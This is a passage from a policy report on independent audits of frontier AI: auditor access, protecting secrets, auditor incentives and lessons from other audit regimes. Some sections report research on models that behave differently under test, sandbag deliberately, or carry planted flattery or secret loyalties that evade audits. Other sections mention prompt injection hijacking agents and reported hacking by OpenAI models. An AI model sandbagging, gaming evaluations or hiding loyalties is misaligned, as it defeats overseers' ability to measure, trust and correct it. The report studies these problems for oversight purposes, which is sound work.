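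Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has large gaps. Its check on employment misses people who recently left the company, used to consult for it or are waiting for a job offer from it. The standard also cannot deal with evaluators who fear losing future access if they write a harsh report. Its supporters could reply that it is only a minimum, and that a small field cannot exclude everyone who has ever worked at an AI company. But the Forum could close at least one gap without losing any experts by requiring evaluators to disclose pending job offers, which would be almost no burden. The problem of future access is harder, and Brundage and colleagues concede that a ban on paying for favourable results does not solve it.

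### The White House accord

Anthropic's October announcement was also a response to politics. On 29 September 2026 the company had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The accord describes four layers of protection but originally set no dates. Stan reports that on 3 December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies.

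| Layer | What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety controls | Announce a plan and timetable | 31 December 2026 |
| Technical safety controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

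The layers make sense together because the internal team looks for problems in the controls, the auditor checks the team's work, and board members who don't run the company hear about both. However, the arrangement is voluntary. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December for work that ends in 2028.

It is also unclear who counts as an auditor. According to Anthropic, the accord lets companies use "auditors or evaluators", but the December deadline is for hiring an auditor. Anthropic has named METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic describes all of these as evaluators. A signatory could therefore hire good evaluators and still not have an audit as Brundage and colleagues define it.

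The accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, which Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls a critical gap. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its safety controls to judge them. Another auditor makes a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that rules would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

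Both critics have a commercial interest. Desai runs Schellman, which offers accredited AI assessments, and a rule that favoured accredited firms would bring it business and might shut out small non-profits. But the text of the accord confirms that the central complaint is correct. The Forum also asks for independence in its letter, although many of its members would like to be hired too.

There is a serious case for leaving the terms loose. The six companies differ, and an audit that suits OpenAI might make little sense for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a route towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions open. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, likewise prefers outside assessments that companies fit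 to the purpose and use "where appropriate", which would leave much to the companies' judgement.

Brundage and colleagues give the best reason for flexible audit standards, which is that standards take years to change while AI models change in months. A company that has to pass a fixed test will also learn to pass it, whether or not its models become safer. But Brundage and colleagues warn that loose standards let companies look for a lenient auditor. They propose keeping the goals of an audit fixed and letting the methods change.

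On that approach, the accord could reasonably leave out which tests an auditor should run, but leaving out independence is much harder to justify. A rule requiring each company to name its auditor, disclose any other business between them and publish the audit's scope would not go out of date when the next model arrived. The companies could do all of this by 31 December without waiting for the White House.

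### What SOC 2 and AIUC-1 show

Few customers see a full audit of an AI company. When the bank asks a supplier for evidence of security, it is more likely to receive a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm examines how the supplier protects its customers' data and systems, then writes the report under rules from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. The auditor might check, for example, that employees lose access on the day they leave and that somebody reviews security alerts. A Type 1 report covers whether these controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, so it is much better evidence.

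A SOC 2 report could support the AI company's claim that its staff cannot freely read the bank's conversations, but it isn't designed to show whether a hostile message can hijack the model. The AI company decides which of its services the report covers. Security is the only one of the five SOC 2 subjects that every report must include. The bank should check that the report covers the service it is buying, and read the list of exceptions, where the auditor records controls that failed.

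AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC). It comes closer to addressing the bank's main worry because it includes technical tests of the agent itself. Desai reports that AIUC and the AICPA now offer it together with a SOC 2 examination, and that testers repeat the technical tests every quarter, which is an improvement on an annual check.

An AIUC-1 certificate shows that an agent met the standard's requirements and withstood a particular set of attacks. It covers the agent and not the company that trained the model, so it does not replace an audit of how that company stores its weights or runs its experiments. The bank would still have to test any payment tool it connected to the agent.

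## How much access does an auditor need, and how can secrets be protected?

An agent that has withstood one set of attacks, as AIUC-1 requires, may still fail the next. The value of its clean record depends on how many tests it passed, how the testers chose them and how much of the system they could see. Most outside testers have had only black-box access, which lets them prove less than people tend to assume.

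### What a clean record proves

Suppose the bank's auditor sends the assistant 3,000 messages and sees no failures. If the assistant fails on a fraction p of messages, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the auditor can rule out any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for a small p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

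If customers have a million conversations a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the auditor cannot tell from these tests. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the auditor would need three million tests without a failure.

Even then, the calculation is valid only if the test messages resemble a random sample of what the assistant will receive. Attackers look for the rare message that succeeds and keep sending it, so the failure rate for their messages can be close to 100%, whatever the average is.

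The calculation also fails if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. METR suspected that Claude Opus 4.6 could tell that many test scenarios were artificial. If a model can do this reliably, more tests of the same kind will only give a more precise measure of how it behaves in tests.

### What deeper access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The paper argues that auditors should be able to see inside the model and should also have "outside-the-box access", which means information about how the owner built it.

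| Access | What the auditor can use | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Examples of failures in the finished model |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word | More precise measurements and better-aimed attacks |
| White-box | The weights, the model's internal activity, and the ability to train it further | Automated searches for failures, and a look at abilities that training has suppressed |
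| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the owner's own test results | Causes of problems, and gaps in the owner's testing |

With the weights, an auditor can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability comes back. This test matters most if someone might steal the weights, since the thief could train the model in the same way.

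A model's internal activity can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. A black-box tester can only try many conversations and look for flattery. But if nobody can work out from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model is much less likely to be treating the two differently.

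Training data may contain material planted to corrupt the model, and documents can reveal shortcuts the owner took. The owner's test results help an auditor with two weeks avoid repeating work the owner has already done.

Access also includes time with the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose three access levels to clarify what the EU's code means by "appropriate" access. These levels describe what an evaluator may see, whereas the AALs describe how confident an auditor is. Black-box access with little background information might be enough for a minor update. Grey-box access would suit a model with much greater abilities, and white-box access would suit an evaluation whose result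 determines whether the model is released.

### Objections to deeper access

A professional algorithm auditor replied to Casper and colleagues within weeks. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) argues that auditors should decide whether a system is harming people and leave engineers to find out why. An auditor who also fixed the problems would have a conflict of interest. The post also recommends using all available historical records, so that the audit covers how the system treated real people.

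This is a good argument for hiring software, where the harm shows up in past decisions. It is weaker for security, because the bank's records can't include attacks that nobody has tried yet.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the minimum for any audit, though they agree that it is sometimes not enough. Black-box results clearly apply to the finished system, whereas training data may not show whether that system is fair, since the same data could produce a fair model or an unfair one. Auditors can also reuse one black-box test on many companies' models. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, compares black-box testing to crash-testing a car, which takes less technical skill than inspecting every part. Seeing a model's internal activity helps only auditors who have the skill to interpret it.

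Owners worry most about theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for a British defence think tank with support from Google, draws on consultations with 39 experts. It lists seven risks of letting outsiders in, including theft of the model, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the work ends. Even grey-box access can leak secrets, because the probabilities a model assigns to words can help an outsider work out its size and design. Supervising visitors also takes up the time of staff who may already be busy with a release.

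Casper and colleagues argue that auditors may pose less of a risk to secrets than employees, whom rival companies regularly recruit. This is plausible for trade secrets but less convincing for model weights, because every extra person with access gives a hostile state another laptop to attack. But most of what Casper and colleagues want does not require the auditor to hold a copy of the weights.

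### What recent experiments found

Researchers have since tested how much access helps by planting hidden behaviour in models and asking auditors to find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that researchers from AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI ran between two teams. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform deliberately on some tests. The other team had 160 hours of staff time to identify those two, using black-box tests and tools that read the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, and wrongly flagged all three models that had not been trained to underperform.

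The internal tools did better than the black-box tests but raised false alarms. Further training worked best, and one worked example of a test question was enough to bring out the full ability of both underperforming models. The training sometimes improved the honest models too, so the auditing team still classified only two of the five models correctly. However, an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model is can train it briefly and measure what it can do afterwards, without proving that it was hiding anything.

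*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found less support for white-box tools, which inspect a model's internals. An AI investigator examined 56 models, each with a planted behaviour such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and made ten guesses at what each behaviour was. At least one guess was right 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat, and 58% of the time with the best tool, which had another model write many varied prompts. No white-box tool did as well, and one did worse than chat alone.

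This is a problem for a simple version of the argument that more access means better audits. But the best tools drew text from the models in ways an ordinary chat window does not allow, so an auditor would still need the owner's help. The investigator was also a fairly small model that often failed to use good evidence its tools had found. A skilled person might have learned more with the same tools.

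The case for letting auditors see training data looks stronger. In an experiment reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), black-box tests missed a planted loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it favoured, and usually missed it even then. A check of the training data did flag suspicious examples. On present evidence, an auditor who has to bargain for access should probably ask for the training data and permission to train the model before asking to study its internal activity.

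### Ways to protect secrets

Auditors have secrets as well, especially their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect auditors' secrets particularly badly.

**Supervised work on site** is the most familiar method. The auditor reads documents in a controlled room or uses a monitored laptop that belongs to the company. Nuclear inspectors also work on site, and Casper and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them. METR and Redwood did a short version of this at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face breach, so it is possible at a leading company. It works well for interviews and incident records. But the auditor has to trust that the company has produced all the relevant records, and the company can see any tests run on a laptop it monitors.

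**Remote interfaces** let auditors work without an on-site visit. The owner keeps the model or data on its own servers and returns only results that both sides have agreed to share. The auditor can first develop the analysis on a mock version, then send it to the owner to run on the real one. According to the research group EleutherAI, an outside evaluator has used software from the non-profit OpenMined to study a language model's private training data this way. OpenAI has also used parts of the approach commercially, letting customers train GPT-3.5 further without giving them its weights.

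When an auditor requests an analysis, it must trust the owner to run it on the real model and return the true result. The owner must be careful about which results it returns, because some that look harmless individually can be combined to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over these requests. This seems necessary, because an owner could otherwise call any awkward request a security risk.

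**Secure hardware** reduces the need for this trust. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose contents even the computer's operator is not supposed to see. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how such an audit would work. One side starts and pays for the enclave, which lets it switch the enclave off but gives it no other advantage. The chip then produces a signed hash of the software inside, so both sides can check what is running. The owner uploads the model, the auditor uploads the test, and each approves the other's code before it runs.

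In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a proprietary, frontier-class model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, the auditing research institute where Brundage works, sent unpublished questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The testers never saw the model's weights, and Google saw neither the questions nor the answers. An earlier trial by Anthropic and AISI had used only GPT-2, a public model from 2019, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

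The pilot was progress, but Flash-Lite is a small model from an older generation than Google's best. The testers also only sent questions and read answers, so the enclave protected a black-box test. In principle, an enclave could also run white-box tests if both sides approved the code.

An auditor who uses an enclave still has to trust the chip's maker. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that recent designs are faster partly because they give up resistance to physical attacks, so the auditor has to trust the cloud company as well. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud. An auditor who seriously suspected Google of cheating would want to use another company's machines, but Google might not want to send its weights there.

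With **cryptographic proofs**, the owner publishes a short fingerprint of the weights, which commits it to that exact model. It can then attach to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or depending on a chip maker. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends this to audits, letting the owner prove how well a model scores on inputs the auditor picks.

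The main obstacle has been speed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that a proof for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes almost 15 minutes, though checking a proof takes seconds at most. Its comparison also includes a much faster result from the company Attestable, which produces proofs for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 at 53 tokens (word fragments) a second. If that speed carries over to larger models, slowness will be a much weaker objection. None of the models named in the comparison is a leading closed model.

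A proof shows that a particular model gave a particular answer, but the auditor still has to decide whether the test was any good. Many of these proof systems also let the owner see the auditor's questions, so they protect only the owner's secrets.

**AI summaries** could help with records too sensitive for an auditor to read. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting an AI tool read them and report only its conclusions. For example, it could go through a year of incident reports and tell the auditor how often staff overruled an alert. The auditor would have to trust that the tool had received every record and summarised them fairly. If the owner supplied both the records and the tool, this would be little better than taking the owner's word. The two sides could instead agree on a model and run it in an enclave, with no memory of what it had read. Even so, text in the records could hijack the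 tool, just as a customer's message could hijack the bank's assistant.

### Is the tested model the one customers use?

A careful audit is of little use to the bank if the assistant runs on a different model from the one audited. The supplier may have updated the model, or switched to a smaller or compressed version to save money. *NanoZK* (2026) points out that cloud customers normally have no technical means of checking which model they are using.

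The simplest check is to compare hashes. The auditor hashes the weights it tested, then asks to hash the weights on the machines that serve customers and checks that the two hashes match. But the owner could show the auditor one machine and serve customers from another.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a system that closes this gap with secure hardware. The audit takes place in an enclave, which publishes a signed record linking the model's hash, the test's hash and the result. When a customer starts a session, another enclave loads the model, compares its hash with the one in the published record, and runs it only if the two match. Each reply comes with a signed statement of which model produced it and how that model did in the audit. If a payment went wrong, the bank could use the statement to prove which model had been running.

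Schnabl and colleagues built a working version with a small Llama model, but it was slow, and processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. They expected newer secure chips to bring the extra cost down to about five times the normal price. A bank might pay that for an assistant that moves money, but probably not for one that answers questions about opening hours.

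A compressed copy of a model has a completely different hash, which complicates the comparison. The system can certify that one model is a compressed copy of another, but the two may not behave alike. In the trial, the compressed Llama answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version, although the two also ran with different settings. The auditor should therefore test the version that customers will get.

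The hash also has to cover more than the weights. A check of the weights alone would have missed the new safety filter that Anthropic gave Fable 5 in July 2026. A complete check of the bank's assistant would also cover its filters, standing instructions and list of tools. The AI company controls some of these and the bank controls the rest, so both would have to take part.

Without special hardware, the auditor can still check for changes by keeping some of the test questions and sending them again later through an ordinary customer account. Facchini did something similar in the study of bias and noticed that GPT-4.1 had changed under the same name. This is cheap, and the bank could do it too. But a model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so it takes many questions to detect a small change, and a new filter that reacts only to rare attacks might not alter any of the answers.

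## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Better access only helps if the auditor is willing to report what it finds. Suppose the AI company behind the bank's assistant pays an auditor $1 million a year. If the auditor concludes that thieves could easily copy the model's weights, the company can hire a more lenient auditor next year. A ban on pay that depends on the findings, like the AI Evaluator Forum's, does not remove this pressure. Most auditors in this position wouldn't lie, but they might give the company the benefit of the doubt more often than they should.

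Raji and colleagues collect evidence of this from other industries. Car owners are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that has failed their car, and stations with more chances to sell other services are more likely to pass cars that should fail. Familiarity can also make inspectors lenient. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient at firms they had inspected before.

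### Enron and the American audit board

The best-known failure is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. Many people think Andersen's fear of losing a very profitable client contributed to the accounting that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates those firms and can fine them. The act also limits the other services auditors can sell to their clients and requires the partner in charge of an audit to change periodically.

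Companies still hire and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the main American financial regulator had supported making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress left this out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Eleven years after the act, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

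The board's inspections seem to help. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors that the board could inspect did better work than those it could not. But most of the auditors it could not inspect audited foreign companies, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a more thorough reform in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996 a court order had required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution in three seasons of the year and reported to the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000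 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, the researchers assigned auditors at random to 233 plants, also chosen at random, and paid the auditors from a central fund. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the assigned auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These auditors earned a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. In the second year, their pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

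Auditors hired by the plants they inspected reported that about 85% of readings were within the legal limits. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 56%, so 29% of the readings were false reports of compliance. The new system cut such reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. This suggests that the incentives made the difference.

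Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator added random assignment of auditors to its rules, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

The trial cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of it. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would gain from a reputation for leniency even with some repeat checks.

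### Would it work for AI?

Pollution measurements are much easier to recheck than AI security audits. An inspector who samples the same pipe in the same way should get a similar number, and a large difference suggests that somebody was careless or dishonest. But two skilled red teams could attack the same model for two weeks and find different flaws without either doing anything wrong. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other, they would probably stick to the most predictable attacks.

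Some parts of an AI audit have a right answer that a second auditor could check, such as whether the first auditor ran the tests it reported, or whether an attack it recorded as blocked still fails on the same version of the model. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having another auditor repeat a whole audit with equivalent access. That would be expensive, but it could show how often competent auditors reach the same conclusion, which nobody knows yet.

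AI auditors are also scarce. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff in total for assessing frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50. Random assignment could remove the reward for leniency even with only two qualified auditors, since each would get about half the work whatever it reported. But it might also assign biologists to inspect a server room, or pick someone who left the audited company last year. Excluding auditors for either reason might leave only one candidate.

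A central fund would not remove an evaluator's fear of losing access, either. It could pay METR, but it could not get METR's staff into Anthropic's offices if Anthropic decided not to invite them back. Assigning auditors would therefore work only if companies had to admit them. The reform in Gujarat also relied on a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity. An honest report on an AI company may change little if nobody has the power to act on it.

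### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, but employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools fall under it. Problems can therefore arise before anyone chooses an auditor. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, but an outsider usually cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring its duty.

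The city agency in charge had trouble too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the criticisms). The agency had examined 32 companies and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's team found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA. The agency had particular difficulty when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's newsletter (copy posted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

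Stricter rules on auditors' independence would not have affected employers that never commissioned an audit. A law on AI audits should therefore determine which companies need one by a criterion that outsiders can check, such as revenue. It should also require a public list of those companies, so that a missing report is obvious.

### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission names the online platforms and search engines that must be audited, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it is meeting its duties, such as removing illegal content and protecting children, and must publish the auditor's report.

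Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Albert (2025) in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* Many of these firms already had business relationships with the platforms. FTI Consulting audited X and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*.

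The auditors often reported breaches even though the platforms paid them. In 2024 every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Gjorgjiev (2026). In 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative opinion overall. But each audit covers many separate duties, and the auditors were satisfied on most of them. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports negative opinions on 11% of the duties in the first year and 6% in the second. KPMG calls this a steady improvement, but it is one of the auditors, and the figures alone can't show whether compliance improved or the auditors became more lenient.

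Researchers have been more critical of how the auditors reached their conclusions. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the first reports and found that EY had skipped 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook because the Commission was already investigating them. For the rest, EY mostly copied the text of the law as its criteria and, where the law was vague, used Meta's own definitions. Facebook, for example, had defined a "timely" response to a user's complaint as one within 72 hours. Under its contract, EY would not interpret the law, so it had little basis for telling Meta that its definitions were too generous.

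The auditors ran few tests of their own, or at least described few. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated that they gave no assurance about how the platforms' algorithms were designed or operated. If an AI audit contained a similar statement about the model, the bank would learn almost nothing about its main worry. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined all 19 first-round services and also found significant problems in how auditors had checked the platforms' transparency reports.

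The auditors stay silent during an investigation because the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. A trade group of large audit firms advises them to withhold their conclusions in many such cases. But Holznagel finds no such exception in Article 37. The exception is also awkward because the Commission tends to investigate where it suspects a serious problem.

FTI did not follow this advice when it audited X. It concluded that X had failed to properly assess how its recommendation software, advertising and use of data added to risks for society. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these points, citing the Commission's investigation, and then hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusions on the matters under investigation. X may have had other reasons for the change, and the law did not require it to keep FTI, but an auditor who saw this would reasonably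 expect to lose a client if it reported harsh findings.

Other cases are more encouraging. Albert reports that only X and AliExpress changed auditors after the first round. Wikipedia kept its auditor and went from no negative opinions to the largest share of negative opinions of any service. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that, in the 2026 round, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running. Pornhub still refuses to verify ages across its site, so FTI's independence has not yet changed what Pornhub does.

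OpenAI will soon have to make the same choice. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Act, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, as Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* explains. OpenAI will then need an independent audit of ChatGPT's duties under the Act every year. Those duties are mostly about harm to users and society, so the audit will not replace a security audit of the company.

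### Comparing the remedies

Raji and colleagues think a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or a central fund should pay. They also want a board to oversee auditors. Brundage and colleagues discuss several payment models but recommend none, because there is so little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They hoped for progress by the end of 2026. The White House accord has no provisions on independence and leaves each company to hire its own auditor.

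| Remedy | What it changes | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public body assigns auditors | The company can't pick a lenient one | Staff to match auditors with companies, and a law that makes companies admit them | Political favouritism or a poor match |
| Companies pay into a common fund | The auditor's fee no longer comes from its client | A levy on the industry | Whoever runs the fund has power over every auditor |
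| Insurers hire the auditor | The client loses money if the auditor misses a problem | Probably higher premiums | Insurers have little interest in harm they don't cover |
| Business customers hire the auditor | The client depends on the system being secure | A share of the fee for each customer | Each customer waits for the others to pay |
| Cooling-off periods | Staff can't move straight between an auditor and its client | Fewer people qualify | The shortage of experts gets worse |
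| Accreditation | Unqualified firms can't do audits | Training and examinations | A qualified firm can still be lenient |
| A supervisor of auditors | Poor work can cost an auditor its licence | Inspectors, who come from the same small pool of experts | The industry or a government gains control of it |

A common fund would need only a small levy. A levy of 0.2% of revenue would raise $1 million from a company with $500 million in revenue, enough for an AAL-2 audit at the low end of the estimates, and the largest companies would pay far more. Deciding who runs the fund would be harder. If an industry body ran it, the companies would still collectively control their auditors' income. A government could assign lenient auditors to companies it favored, but a random draw from a list of qualified auditors would make this more difficult.

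Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers deserves particular attention. If an insurer has agreed to cover the bank's losses from a hijacked assistant, it has good reason to want a strict auditor. But some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI, and an insurer's losses stop at the limit of its policy, so it has less reason to look for disasters that would go far beyond it. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance fits the everyday risks of using AI better than the very uncertain risks of developing frontier models. (Two of the contributors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit if insurers took on this role.)

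Some evidence supports letting customers pay. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency that charged companies seemed to have more business at stake. A group of banks could similarly hire an auditor, but they would also need contracts requiring the AI company to open its records.

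Cooling-off periods are simple to require but hard to apply in such a small field. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who have recently left an AI company could do narrow technical work on an audit without leading it. They also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they examine. This could exclude many good candidates, because former employees often own shares in private AI companies and cannot sell them quickly.

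Limits on how much an auditor earns from one client raise a similar problem. In other fields the limit is typically 10% or 15% of the auditor's yearly fees. An auditor whose income came in equal shares from the six companies in the White House accord would get about 17% from each, so it would need other clients or a higher limit.

Accreditation alone does not guarantee honest audits, since auditors in Gujarat had certificates and still filed false reports. It is more useful when somebody inspects the auditors' work afterwards. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, which would write standards, inspect auditors and revoke their credentials. Governments would approve its standards, but it could pay more than a government agency and so compete better for experts. To keep it independent, Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments appoint board members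 and that some seats go to people from outside both the AI and the auditing industries.

Supervision would not prevent every failure. Albert notes that Britain's regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X. Supervision could also make the shortage worse if small auditors turned down the riskiest systems for fear of ruinous penalties or lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues therefore support some legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as victims can still hold someone responsible.

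Companies could adopt some safeguards without waiting for a law. An AI company could let its business customers choose the auditor from a shortlist. The company could then sign a three-year contract with that auditor and pay the whole fee in advance, an arrangement credit rating agencies accepted in a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general. An auditor that had already been paid could more easily report an awkward finding in the first year, though the pressure to please the company would return as the contract came up for renewal. The company could also promise that if it ever dropped an auditor, it would publish its reasons and the auditor's reply.

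## How should the work be divided among owners, platforms, users and authorities?

Even an honest auditor with secure pay sees only what its contract covers, and someone else has to act on the report. Some people would leave most of the checking to the companies, some to private auditors with a public supervisor, and some to governments. Others want researchers, campaigners and the people an AI system affects to have their own right to examine it. Most of them would also give the other groups a role, so they disagree mainly about who makes the final decision when a company refuses to cooperate.

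### Companies police themselves

The Trump administration comes closest to this position. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" when they signed the voluntary White House accord in September 2026. Trump relied on the companies partly because, he said, the models are so complex that it is hard for someone to come in and examine them. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with people who misuse the models.

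One worry is that a company may know about a danger and do nothing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI's staff did their part of the self-policing by raising warnings, but this did not prevent the hacking.

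Supporters can reply that courts still hold companies liable for their mistakes. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. However, Anthropic has warned investors that legal claims over its products could be "significant and unpredictable", and a company can't easily plan for claims it can't predict. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the chief executives of two signatories, called the accord only a start.

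The Cato Institute's Londoño welcomed the accord with reservations, but he had been much more critical of the government's unpublished framework for voluntary testing. In an August post quoted in the institute's *Cato's Londoño* (2026), he asked how people would know that a model was safe if they could not see the tests or the results. The same objection applies to companies' promises, because customers cannot punish a company for breaking a promise if they never find out.

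### Private auditors with a public supervisor

Brundage and colleagues want private firms and non-profits to do most of the auditing. Governments would set minimum standards for auditors' independence and competence, supervise them, and punish negligent or misleading audits. Financial auditing already works roughly like this.

Brundage and colleagues would rather not make governments the main auditors, partly because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to adapt as quickly as the models change. They are also concerned about power, since governments already write the rules for AI, enforce them and run national security policy. But they reject a purely private system too, because it would lack democratic accountability.

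A supervisor needs some of the expertise that governments are said to lack. An official who cannot judge a red team's report cannot tell whether the auditor was negligent. But supervision takes fewer people than auditing, so limited expertise is a reason to start small rather than give up.

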